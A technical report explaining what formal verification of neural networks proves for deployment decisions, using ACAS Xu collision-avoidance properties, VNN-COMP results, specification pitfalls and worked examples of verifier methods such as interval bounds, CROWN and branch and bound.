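# Deciding Whether a Neural Network Is Safe to Deploy: What Verification Proves and What It Leaves Open

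## What a verification verdict says about a network

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves. An engineer specifies a range of inputs and a limit on the outputs, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the outputs stay within the limit for every input in the range. Verification is part of formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves statements about hardware and software. Interest in it comes mostly from safety-critical uses such as vehicles, robots and aircraft, where one bad output can cause an accident even if the network does well on average.

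Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirteen tools took part and that the best of them settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. So verifiers work, at least on the kinds of problem that the competing teams vote to include. How much an engineer can conclude from a favorable verdict depends on exactly what the verifier has proved.

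### A trained network is a fixed function

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the preceding layer by its weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights and biases. After training they are fixed, so the network is an ordinary mathematical function that always gives the same output for the same input.

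The simple function in most of the networks discussed here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative number with 0, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, the paper that introduced one of the first verifiers able to handle networks of realistic size, write a whole layer as

Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ),

where Vᵢ is the list of values in layer i, Wᵢ the table of weights and Bᵢ the list of biases. A ReLU has one bend and is otherwise straight. A network of ReLUs is therefore, as Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, point out, a continuous function that consists of flat pieces joined at their edges. On any one piece the output is a plain linear formula in the inputs.

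Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network small enough to work through by hand. It has one input x, two hidden units and one output y. With weights of 1 and −1, the hidden units compute h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and the output is y = h₁ − h₂. For x = 0.75, the hidden values are 0.75 and 0, so y = 0.75. For x = −2, they are 0 and 2, so y = −2. The network has no practical use, but because its output always equals its input, anyone can check a claim about it.

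### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Suppose someone claims that y never exceeds 0.999 when x lies between 0 and 1. Every x above 0.999 violates this claim, but those inputs make up only a thousandth of the range. A tester who draws 1,000 inputs at random has a 37% chance of missing all of them (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). More draws reduce that chance but never eliminate it. A regular grid does no better in general. With five inputs and 100 values of each, the tester must run ten billion cases, and the points between them remain untested.

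Some searches are guided towards bad outputs instead of sampling inputs blindly, and they find failures much faster. Dutta and colleagues still rightly class them as testing, because failing to find a bad output does not prove that none exists.

A proof, by contrast, can cover infinitely many inputs. For example, we can prove that y is never negative when x is between 0 and 1. If x is at least 0, then −x is at most 0, so h₂ = 0, h₁ = x, and y = x, which is not negative. This covers every input in the range because the reasoning doesn't depend on a particular value of x. A verifier automates this kind of reasoning for networks with far more units. The difficulty is that each unit can be on either side of its bend.

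### Properties and verdicts

A verifier checks a claim called a *property*, which consists of an *input set* and an *output constraint*. The property holds if the output meets the constraint for every input in the set. In the last example, the input set is 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the output constraint is y ≥ 0. Much of the literature calls the two parts the precondition and postcondition.

The *verdict* is the verifier's answer, and there are three of them.

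| Verdict | What many tools print | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | unsat | No input in the input set breaks the output constraint |
| Violated | sat | At least one input in the set breaks it |
| Unknown | unknown, timeout | The tool stopped without settling the question |

A verification tool prints "sat" when some input in the set makes the network violate the requirement, and "unsat" when none does. Newcomers naturally misread "sat" as "requirement satisfied". Both words come from satisfiability solvers, programs that look for values meeting a list of conditions. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the tool's task as deciding whether there is an x such that P(x) and Q(N(x)) are both true, where N is the network, P describes the input set, and Q is the *negation* of the output constraint. An x that meets both conditions is therefore an input on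 which the network fails.

A *counterexample* is an input in the input set whose output breaks the constraint. For example, x = 0.9995 is a counterexample to the false claim that y ≤ 0.999. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once, except in borderline cases where rounding decides the answer. No such quick check exists for "holds". The competition rules reflect this difference. When two tools disagree, the organisers require a valid counterexample from the tool that reported a violation, and they accept its answer only if it provides one. A longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to also require tools to produce a checkable proof whenever they print "unsat".

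A *sound* verifier returns "holds" only when the property holds. A *complete* verifier, given enough time, proves every property that holds. It is easy to achieve one without the other. A program that always prints "unknown" is sound, while one that always prints "holds" is complete by this definition but dangerous. SobolBox, a 2026 contest entrant, samples the network and searches for its extreme outputs, and its author describes its "unsat" answers as high-confidence but unsound. SuperSimple, a baseline tool in the same contest, attempts a quick proof and prints "unknown" if that fails, so its method is incomplete. PyRAT's developers state in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that their tool is sound and, for ReLU networks, complete.

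A complete tool is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has enough time. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding such properties for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. A complete tool with a deadline will therefore still return "unknown" sometimes. The competition's scoring seems about right for safety work. It awards 10 points for a correct answer, nothing for "unknown" and minus 150 for a wrong answer, so one wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones.

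A "violated" verdict also doesn't show how much of the input set fails. In a small network described by Marzari and colleagues, 8,951 of 10,201 grid points (87.7%) violate the property. In the example above the figure was 0.1%, but both networks get the same verdict. The share of the input set, by volume, on which a property fails is its *violation rate*, and computing it exactly is even harder than finding one failure.

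### The ACAS Xu research networks

Researchers learned most of what they know about verifying networks for physical systems from one family of examples, the ACAS Xu networks. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. About once a second, it takes measurements of a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and issues one of five advisories to its own aircraft, called the ownship. The advisories are clear of conflict (carry on), weak left and weak right (turn at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (turn at 3 degrees per second).

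The designers first computed the advisories as a lookup table with a score for every advisory in every situation. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that even after the designers had thinned the table by a factor of 180, it covered 120 million situations and took up more than 2 gigabytes, while the limit on older avionics hardware was about 120 megabytes. Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. It took up only 2.4 megabytes but ran fifty times slower than the table, so they divided the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Only the network that matches the current combination runs.

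Fixing those two quantities leaves each network with five numerical inputs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, give the system's intended operating ranges, which are taken from the training ranges.

| Input | Operating range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π rad |
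| Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π rad |
| Speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |

Each network in the public benchmark has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and about 13,000 weights and biases. (Julian and colleagues describe a version with 45 units per layer.) The benchmark network returns five scores, one per advisory, and the advisory with the lowest score is selected. Julian and colleagues instead select the highest score in their paper. If someone writes a property using the wrong convention, a valid proof of it will establish the wrong claim.

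The networks also show how differently simulation and proof measure the same thing. Over 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks of Julian and colleagues had a near mid-air collision probability of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, slightly better than the table's 1.472 × 10⁻⁴. They add that simulation cannot guarantee correct behaviour in all possible states. Katz and colleagues had meanwhile put ten properties to the benchmark networks and obtained every kind of verdict:

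- Property 3 concerns an intruder directly ahead, for which the network must not advise clear of conflict. It held on all 42 networks they tried.
- Property 7 forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large. The verifier ran out of time.
- Property 8 requires a network that last advised weak left, again with large vertical separation, to advise either weak left or clear of conflict. The verifier found a counterexample, and on that input the network disagreed with the lookup table.

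A counterexample shows that a network fails on one particular input. The network can still perform well on average over the inputs it typically encounters.

These 45 networks are an early prototype used for research, not the fielded collision-avoidance system, so no verdict on them carries over to that system. Researchers still use them as a benchmark because they are small and have properties that are meaningful to a pilot. The 2026 competition included four properties on all 45 networks and six on a single network each, for a total of 186 problems. Some of these problems once took days, but in the 2025 round Kaulen and colleagues allowed each tool 116 seconds.

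### From a verdict to a decision

A verification verdict is about whether one function satisfies one output constraint on one input set. Deciding whether to deploy a product requires evidence about how the whole product will behave where it is used, for as long as it is used. For example, an operator who wants to fly a drone over a harbour for the next three years needs to know whether it will hit anything, but a verdict might establish only that a function of five variables keeps one score from being the lowest. The central question in the rest of this report is what else must be true, and what evidence could show it, before a set of verdicts justifies deployment.

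A verification verdict does not settle whether a network is safe to deploy, for five reasons. First, the property may be the wrong one. Katz and colleagues found that property 2, which says that clear of conflict must never be the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is distant and slow, failed on 35 networks, and the behaviour was later judged acceptable. Second, the verifier may have a bug. Ladner and colleagues list at least one result that was incorrect or lacked its counterexample for eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner. Third, the running program may differ from the model in the proof. One reason is that computers round numbers, while many proofs assume exact arithmetic. Fourth, the surrounding system may fail even when each output is acceptable, because every turn changes the next input. Bak and Tran found collisions when they analysed the ACAS Xu networks together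 with the aircraft's motion, even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flew straight. Fifth, real inputs may fall outside the *verified domain*, the union of the input sets on which someone has proved properties. For example, a proof for intruder speeds up to 1,200 feet per second does not cover an intruder at 1,300.

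## Describing the environment as input ranges and output constraints

The person who writes a property usually starts with a plain-language description of the conditions under which the system should work, such as "passenger aircraft at cruising height, in good weather, with working GPS". Engineers call this description the *operational design domain* (ODD). The writer then has to translate it into an input set and an output constraint. The verifier can't detect a mistake in this translation, because it checks the network only against the resulting property.

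### From operating conditions to input ranges

Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) worked through such a translation at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) for PYCASX, an experimental collision-avoidance system modelled on the ACAS X family, in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. The system's neural-network components include HCAS, which gives horizontal advisories, and VCAS, which gives vertical ones.

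The DLR team first described who uses the system and in what situations. They used that description to list the operating conditions of the whole system, each with a range and a note on whether the ODD includes or excludes it. They then split the system into functions to find out which ones the networks perform. For each network, they went through the list again and decided whether each condition sets a physical range or influences how the aircraft behave, and whether it matters for that network's task. Finally, they restated the remaining conditions in the quantities that the network works with, which produced a separate ODD for each network.

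| Condition for the whole system | Treatment in the networks' ODDs |
|---|---|
| Airspeed of each aircraft from 0 to 600 knots | HCAS keeps the range |
| Any latitude and longitude | HCAS has the distance to the intruder (0 to 122,000 ft) and its direction |
| Altitude from 10,000 to 66,000 ft | VCAS has the difference in altitude (−10,000 to 10,000 ft) |
| No terrain or buildings | Dropped, because other equipment warns of them |
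| No adverse weather | Dropped |
| Aeroplanes only | Kept as a condition on the data and on use |
| Up to 0.06 intruders per square nautical mile | Dropped |
| GPS positions | Kept, with the error assumed to be zero |
| A pilot carries out the advisory | Kept, with a reaction time of 0 seconds |

Some of these ranges follow from others, so a reviewer can recompute them. If one aircraft climbs at 5,000 feet per minute and the other descends at the same rate, they close 10,000 feet in 60 seconds, the longest warning time in the ODD. If two aircraft fly head-on at 600 knots each, they close about 121,500 feet (20 nautical miles) in the same time, which matches the upper limit on distance. Raising the speed limit would therefore require raising the distance limit too.

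Conditions with no matching network input need to be recorded separately. In the table format that Werner and colleagues use, any condition not listed is assumed to have no effect on the system, and they say developers must validate this assumption. The density limit, for example, has no matching input. At 0.06 aircraft per square nautical mile, it allows 75 aircraft within a radius of 20 nautical miles, but each network advises on one intruder at a time. A separate component then picks the strongest advisory, provided the advisories don't conflict, so a proof about HCAS alone covers only pairs of aircraft.

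The DLR team set the GPS error to zero because GPS is accurate and only uncommon events such as solar storms cause large errors. They set the pilot's reaction time to zero to match earlier research. The zero reaction time is harder to defend for a real cockpit, because at the highest closing speed the aircraft get about 2,000 feet closer for every second the pilot hesitates. An engineer can still prove properties under such assumptions, but should note beside each one who will make sure it is true, such as the sensor team or the people who write the pilots' procedures.

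Three published descriptions of horizontal collision avoidance show how much the result depends on who does the translation. The first is the set of operating ranges already given for the ACAS Xu research networks, which Katz and colleagues use in property 7. The second is the ODD that Werner and colleagues give for HCAS, and the third is an older ODD for ACAS Xu by the MLEAP consortium, which Werner and colleagues reproduce.

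| Quantity | Katz and colleagues, ACAS Xu | Werner and colleagues, HCAS | MLEAP, ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder (ft) | 0 to 60,760 | 0 to 122,000 | 499 to 185,318 |
| Speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 0 to 1,013 ft/s (600 knots) | 50 to 1,200 |
| Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 0 to 1,013 ft/s (600 knots) | 0 to 1,200 |

The table leaves out the unit of the MLEAP speeds because the caption in the DLR paper gives feet per minute, which would mean the fastest aircraft in the ODD flies at 12 knots. The unit is almost certainly feet per second, as in the benchmark. The difference in distances matters more, because a proof over the whole benchmark domain would cover a third of MLEAP's distance range for nominally the same system.

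Werner and colleagues criticise the MLEAP version for containing only six ranges, with no aircraft type or turning ability. The criticism is fair, because the best advisory depends on how fast an aircraft can turn, and if no aircraft type is specified, the training data could consist entirely of helicopters. However, most of the extra rows will never appear in a property, because the verifier works only with the network's inputs, so they belong in the record of assumptions.

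### From a hazard to an output constraint

The output constraint should come from a hazard, an event that the system must prevent. An engineer works backwards from the hazard to the outputs that would make it unavoidable. *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks* (Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues, 2020) describes this for a controller that sets a car's acceleration as it follows another car, where the hazard is a collision. The paper defines the highest safe acceleration as the largest one after which the car can still brake, within limits on deceleration and jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes), without coming closer than a minimum distance to the car ahead.

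A simplified version shows the calculation. Let d be the gap to the car ahead, m the minimum distance, w the speed at which the gap is closing, and b the available braking. Suppose the car ahead holds its speed and our car accelerates at a for one second before it brakes. The car then uses up w + a/2 metres of the gap in the first second, and (w + a)²/(2b) metres while it brakes down to the speed of the car ahead. The requirement is

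w + a/2 + (w + a)²/(2b) ≤ d − m.

With a gap of 40 metres, a minimum gap of 10 metres, a closing speed of 10 metres per second and braking of 3 metres per second squared, the acceleration a can be at most 0.84 metres per second squared. If the gap is 35 metres, the limit falls to −0.44, so the car must slow down.

The limit changes with the input, but a simple output constraint is one fixed number for the whole input set. The easy solution is to apply the strictest limit in the set everywhere. For gaps of 40 to 60 metres and closing speeds of 0 to 10 metres per second, this means requiring a ≤ 0.84. That is safe but too strict at 60 metres, where the network may fail the property even though its acceleration is harmless. Splitting the input set into smaller pieces, each with its own limit, reduces the problem.

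Some engineers change the network instead. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark for an aircraft taxiing system in which the permitted output depends on the aircraft's position and heading. The competition's file format could not express this, so the proposers added connections that copy the inputs to the output layer, where a constraint can compare them with the original outputs. For a benchmark on electric power flow, other proposers built the entire constraint calculation, including sines and cosines, into the network. Both solutions work, but a reviewer then has to check the added layers as carefully as the property.

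In their derivation, Brosowsky and colleagues also assume that the car ahead keeps its current acceleration. In the example, an acceleration of 0.84 uses the entire margin, so if the car ahead brakes even slightly, the gap shrinks below 10 metres. A proof that the network never exceeds the limit would still be correct.

### Property 3 of the ACAS Xu networks

Property 3 forbids the output "clear of conflict" when an oncoming intruder is directly ahead, because the ownship could continue towards it. In the appendix to their paper, Katz and colleagues define the input set by giving both lower and upper limits for two inputs and only lower limits for the other three, whose upper limits come from the full input domain.

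| Input | Range in property 3 | Full range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | 0 to 60,760 ft | 0.49% |
| Direction of the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 rad | −π to π rad | 1.9% |
| Heading of the intruder | 3.10 to π rad | −π to π rad | 0.66% |
| Speed of the ownship | 980 to 1,200 ft/s | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 20% |
| Speed of the intruder | 960 to 1,200 ft/s | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 20% |

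Multiplying the five shares gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, or about 1 in 40 million, even though none of the ranges looks absurdly narrow by itself. The verdict "holds on 42 networks" therefore covers about one forty-millionth of each network's input domain.

Property 3 also covers an odd part of the domain, where the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 to 2,400 feet per second and meet in less than a second. Even if the ownship begins a strong turn instantly, it moves sideways by at most about 22 feet before they meet. Property 3 is a reasonable check that the network doesn't respond absurdly to an extreme case, but it is weak evidence that the system avoids collisions, because hardly any advisory can help by then.

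A property that covers a small volume can still be important. Property 1 limits the clear-of-conflict score when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and much slower. Its input set is about 1 in 5,000 of the domain, roughly eight thousand times as large as property 3's, but little can go wrong in that situation.

Volume also depends on how the designers encoded the inputs. The networks take the intruder's position as a distance and an angle, so a strip 300 feet deep has the same volume whether it is near the ownship or at the edge of the range, where it covers far more ground. Measured by area on the map instead, property 3 covers only 1 in 740 million of the domain, though the network and the traffic are the same.

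Neither figure measures how often inputs occur, so an input set with a tiny volume could contain most of the situations that a network meets in service. An engineer needs data on real traffic to weight the inputs by frequency. The DLR tables have a column for the distribution of each quantity, but Werner and colleagues could fill it in only for the constants because the other distributions depend on data they had yet to collect.

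### Why camera images resist this method

A camera image is also a list of numbers, typically three for each pixel, but no range of pixel values corresponds to "rain" or "pedestrian". If two photographs show the same street, one with a pedestrian on the left and the other with one on the right, the narrowest set of pixel ranges that contains both also contains the street with two pedestrians and the street with none, because each pixel can take its value from either photograph. If an engineer used these ranges to specify that the car must brake for a pedestrian, the network would also have to brake for an empty street.

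*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports that if every pixel can take any value, verification always produces counterexamples. Experts reject these counterexamples, such as images without any texture, because they are so far from anything seen in practice. Researchers have tried several other ways to describe the inputs.

**Small perturbations.** The engineer takes a test image, lets each pixel value change by a small amount, and requires the network's answer to stay the same. In one benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe, the images have 3,072 values and each may change by 1/255, a single step of brightness. In another, with a network of 138 million parameters, the perturbation ranges from a single pixel to all of them. These input sets have the advantage of containing exactly what the engineer specifies. However,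 they leave out every image that looks different from the test images, such as one taken in rain, which changes pixel values by far more than one step. The proportion of images verified in such a benchmark can also mislead, because it depends on which images were kept. The 3,072-value benchmark excludes most images for which an attack found a counterexample, along with those that a simple method could easily verify.

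An engineer can also vary how a camera sees a fixed scene. A sideways shear of strength s moves each point at height y sideways by s × y. In an image 100 pixels high, s = 0.1 moves the top row by about 10 pixels. Every pixel value is a function of s, so a property for −0.1 ≤ s ≤ 0.1 has only one input variable, but it covers images whose pixels can differ from the original by much more than one brightness step. Camera movement can be described similarly if the engineer knows the distance to every visible surface. But a moving camera also uncovers surfaces hidden in the original image, and the formula has no values for them. The input set still excludes new objects, different weather and different light.

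**Generative models of the scene.** The engineer can put an image-generating network in front of the network under test and state the property in terms of the generator's inputs. In a benchmark described by Kaulen and colleagues, the generator produces a camera image from the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. The network under test estimates the distance from this image, and the estimate must stay within a range slightly wider than the range of input distances. The taxiing benchmark mentioned earlier is similar. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the environment.

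Using an image generator brings back physical quantities with proper ranges, but the resulting properties describe generated images rather than a real road or taxiway. If the generator never learned to draw wet tarmac, no setting of its inputs will produce it, and nobody can tell which weather an input range of −0.8 to 0.8 covers. In the distance benchmark, the estimating network also took part in the generator's training, so the two may agree with each other and both be wrong about real images.

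Cheng and colleagues studied a network developed by Audi that turns camera images into the next waypoint and orientation for a car. People first label images according to whether a condition holds, such as the road bending strongly to the right. The researchers then train a small classifier, called a characteriser, to recognise the condition from the values of units close to the network's output, so they don't have to describe it in pixels. The verifier looks for unit values for which the characteriser detects the condition and the network gives a dangerous output. It has to analyse only the last few layers, which makes even very large networks manageable.

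To exclude unrealistic values, the researchers limited each unit's value to the range observed on the training images, which came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway. They proved that while the values stay within these ranges, the network never outputs far-left steering when the road bends right. A monitor must therefore check the values against the ranges while the car drives. The researchers could not prove the same for steering straight ahead, and suspected that the network itself was the reason.

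The characteriser can also miss images that show the condition. Cheng and colleagues use γ for the probability that an image shows the condition and the characteriser fails to recognise it, and they give the resulting guarantee as 1 − γ. Because γ is a share of all images, this guarantee can be high even when the characteriser misses many of the images that show a rare condition. Suppose 5% of images show a strong right bend and γ is 1%. The guarantee is then 99%, but the proof leaves out a fifth of the images that show the bend.

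The method fails for some conditions. When the researchers tried to recognise traffic in adjacent lanes, the characteriser did little better than chance. They attribute this to the network discarding information that it doesn't need for its output, which leaves nothing to recognise by the last layers. This is a problem for safety work, because engineers would especially want to write properties about conditions that the network wrongly ignores.

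Perturbation proofs are dependable but cover very little. Generators and characterisers cover more, but a deployment decision that relies on them needs separate evidence about a second trained network.

### How specifications go wrong, and how a reviewer would notice

An empty input set makes the verdict misleading, because any property holds when no input can violate it. For the two-neuron network, whose output always equals its input, the property "y ≥ 100 whenever x is at least 2 and at most 1" holds because no x meets both conditions. Using the wrong unit can also empty the set, for example if someone enters the lower bound on the intruder's heading as 177.6, in degrees, when the network takes radians up to π.

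A reviewer can find this error by keeping the input set and replacing the output constraint with one that no output can meet. The verdict must then be "violated". Werner and colleagues also propose translating the whole ODD into a formal language so that a solver can check it for contradictions before anyone writes a property.

Other input sets contain points that never occur in operation. If the HCAS team reused property 3 unchanged, only about 3% of its input set, by volume, would fall within their speed limit of 600 knots. Even for ACAS Xu, some points in the set may never occur. One of the networks applies when the previous advisory was clear of conflict and the aircraft have already lost vertical separation. A second earlier, the intruder was at most 4,200 feet ahead and closing fast, so a working system should already have advised a turn, unless it detected the intruder late. A reviewer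 should pick a few points from the set, work out what happened just before each one, and look for similar cases in recorded or simulated flights.

Ranges can also disagree with the sentence that describes them. The description of property 8 includes only a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of weak left. Its ranges also restrict it to intruders behind the ownship, flying in nearly the same direction, with both aircraft at 600 feet per second or more. Property 4 fixes the intruder's heading at 0, so its input set has no volume and excludes an intruder whose heading differs by even a thousandth of a radian. Property 6 allows distances up to 62,000 feet, although the domain ends at 60,760. Reviewers can catch all of these problems by writing a new description from the ranges alone and comparing it with the original.

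An output constraint may permit the hazard it should exclude. Property 3 rules out the clear-of-conflict advisory but accepts any turn, including a left turn when the intruder is slightly to the left. Property 1 requires the clear-of-conflict score to be at most 1,500, but a network can satisfy that while giving a strong turn an even lower score. A reviewer can find such gaps by working out what the aircraft would do after the worst output the constraint allows.

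The opposite mistake, a constraint that forbids acceptable behaviour, usually shows up as a counterexample during verification, but someone still has to decide whether the network or the property is wrong. Property 2 failed for this reason. Katz and colleagues explain that the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

The verifier gives no verdict on a missing property, so its results won't reveal the gap. Property 5 requires a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left, but the list has no mirror-image property for the same network with the intruder on the right. Property 3 has a similar gap. Headings of 3.12 and −3.12 radians differ by only about 2.5 degrees, since π and −π are the same direction, but the input set includes only the first. The file format allows several alternative ranges in one property,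 so the missing range is easy to add once someone notices it. A reviewer should start from the list of hazards and the ODD, look for a property that covers each hazard in each part of the ODD, and repeat the check with left and right swapped.

The last common error is to treat inputs as independent when they aren't. Suppose a network receives the distance to an obstacle, the closing speed, and the time to impact, which is the distance divided by the speed. For distances of 1,000 to 2,000 feet and speeds of 100 to 200 feet per second, the time is between 5 and 20 seconds. But the three ranges also allow a distance of 1,000 feet, a speed of 200 feet per second, and a time of 20 seconds, when the true time is 5 seconds. The DLR table format has this weakness because, as Werner and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot express a rule such as "under these flight rules, this range is narrower", so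 it can give only the combined range for all cases.

Extra combinations do no harm if the property holds, because the proof covers the possible inputs along with the impossible ones. They cause trouble when the verdict is "violated", since the counterexample may be physically impossible. The power-flow benchmark's proposers accept this, and Kaulen and colleagues reproduce their remark that the benchmark's changes to the electrical loads do not exactly match physical laws. A reviewer can check a counterexample by recomputing each derived quantity from the others. If the values disagree, the engineer should add the missing relation to the input set or calculate the network's derived inputs from the basic ones, rather than narrow a range until the counterexample disappears. Narrowing the time to impact to between 5 and 10 seconds would remove the impossible point above, but it would also remove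 a physically possible one, an obstacle 2,000 feet away at 100 feet per second.

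## Running the verifier

To run a verifier, an engineer supplies the network (usually as an ONNX file), the property in VNN-LIB format, and a time limit. The tool then tries a series of methods, from quick and rough to slow and exact, until one proves or disproves the property or the time runs out.

We can work through all of these methods by hand on a second two-neuron network. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, its hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and its output is y = h₁ + h₂. At least one hidden unit is always 0 and the other equals |x₁ − x₂|, so y = |x₁ − x₂|, which ranges from 0 to 1. The property y ≤ 1 therefore holds for all inputs, but y ≤ 0.8 does not. A verifier has to establish both results from the weights.

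### Searching for a counterexample

Many tools search for a counterexample first, since finding one ends the run. SuperSimple, the baseline tool, does this with projected gradient descent. It starts from an input, works out which small change moves the output most towards breaking the constraint, and makes that change. It then moves any value that has left its range back to the edge of that range.

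Suppose the property to check is y ≤ 0.8 and the search starts at (0.6, 0.4), where y = 0.2. Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ both increase y. With steps of 0.2, the search moves to (0.8, 0.2), where y = 0.6, and then to (1, 0), where y = 1. That input is a counterexample, so the verifier returns "violated".

A search that starts at (0.5, 0.5) stays there. Both hidden units are exactly at their bend, where most software sets the slope of a ReLU to 0, so the search has no direction to follow. Tools therefore restart from many points. For y ≤ 1, every restart will fail to find a counterexample, and the tool needs a proof.

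### Bounding the output

The simplest kind of proof, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper limit for every value through the network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the rule for a layer with weights W and biases b as

l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b,  u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where l and u are the limits on the incoming values, W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. To find the lowest possible sum, the rule takes the lowest incoming value wherever the weight is positive and the highest wherever it is negative. The ReLU then replaces any negative limit with 0.

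In the example, x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1, and so does x₂ − x₁. Each hidden unit therefore lies between 0 and 1, and y between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove y ≤ 1, so a tool with no other method prints "unknown". No input makes both hidden units equal 1 at once, as y = 2 would require, but the intervals don't record that both units depend on the same difference. The excess width usually grows with every layer, so plain intervals are nearly useless on deep networks.

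Linear bound propagation, best known under the name CROWN, keeps track of the dependence by bounding each unit with a formula in the inputs. If the sum z entering a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. The upper bound is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. With l = −1 and u = 1, this gives h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. When the tool adds the two formulas, the inputs cancel and leave y ≤ 1, which is the property.

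The lower bound depends on the choice of slope. With λ = 1 for h₁ and λ = 0 for h₂, the result is y ≥ x₁ − x₂, which can be as low as −1. With λ = 0 for both, it is y ≥ 0, which is exact. A refinement called α-CROWN iteratively adjusts each unit's slope to make the bounds as tight as it can.

Even the best slopes are sometimes not enough. Take the network from the first section, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), whose output always equals its input, and try to prove that y exceeds x by at most 0.25 when x lies between −1 and 1. The linear bounds give

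y − x ≤ (x + 1)/2 + λx − x = 1/2 + (λ − 1/2)x.

Even the best slope, λ = 1/2, leaves a bound of 0.5, although the true difference is 0. Interval and linear methods are sound, because the range they compute always contains the true range, but they are incomplete.

### Splitting into cases

When the bounds are too loose, a complete verifier divides the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. If a case remains undecided, the tool divides it again. This procedure is called branch and bound.

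Verifiers for ReLU networks often split the problem into cases by whether the input to a unit is above or below zero. In the two-input example, if x₁ ≥ x₂, then x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ − x₁ lies between −1 and 0, so plain interval bounds are enough to show that h₂ = 0 and y ≤ 1. The case x₂ ≥ x₁ is the same with the inputs swapped. The two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1 always holds. Splitting at x = 0 also works for the network on which the linear bounds failed, because y − x is exactly 0 on each side.

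A tool can also split the input ranges. Halving both ranges in the example produces four squares, and plain intervals give y ≤ 1 on each. Halving every range produces 32 boxes for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, but 2³⁰⁷² boxes for a small colour image with 3,072 values. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits inputs on small problems and units on larger ReLU networks.

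For a ReLU network, the splitting must end, because once every unit is fixed to one side, the output is a linear formula in the inputs and a standard solver can find its exact maximum. In the case x₁ ≥ x₂, that maximum is 1, at the input (1, 0), so branch and bound would find this counterexample to y ≤ 0.8 if the search had missed it. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, includes the conditions of each case directly in its linear bounds, so it can bound thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU) without calling a solver for each.

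### Exact encodings for general solvers

An engineer can also translate the whole question into a form that an existing solver accepts. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes logical conditions that contain arithmetic, so the engineer writes each ReLU as "either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0". The engineer adds the input ranges and the negated output constraint, here y > 1, and the solver searches for values that meet all the conditions. Reluplex, the 2017 verifier by Katz and colleagues, is an SMT solver that delays choosing between the two cases of each ReLU until it has to.

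NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses another technique from such solvers. When a combination of choices turns out to be impossible, it records the combination and skips every later case that contains it. In the example, h₁ and h₂ can't both be positive, which rules out only one case out of four, but in a large network one recorded conflict can rule out a great many.

A mixed-integer solver maximises or minimises a formula under linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable δ that is 1 if the unit is on its positive side and 0 otherwise, with the conditions

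h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

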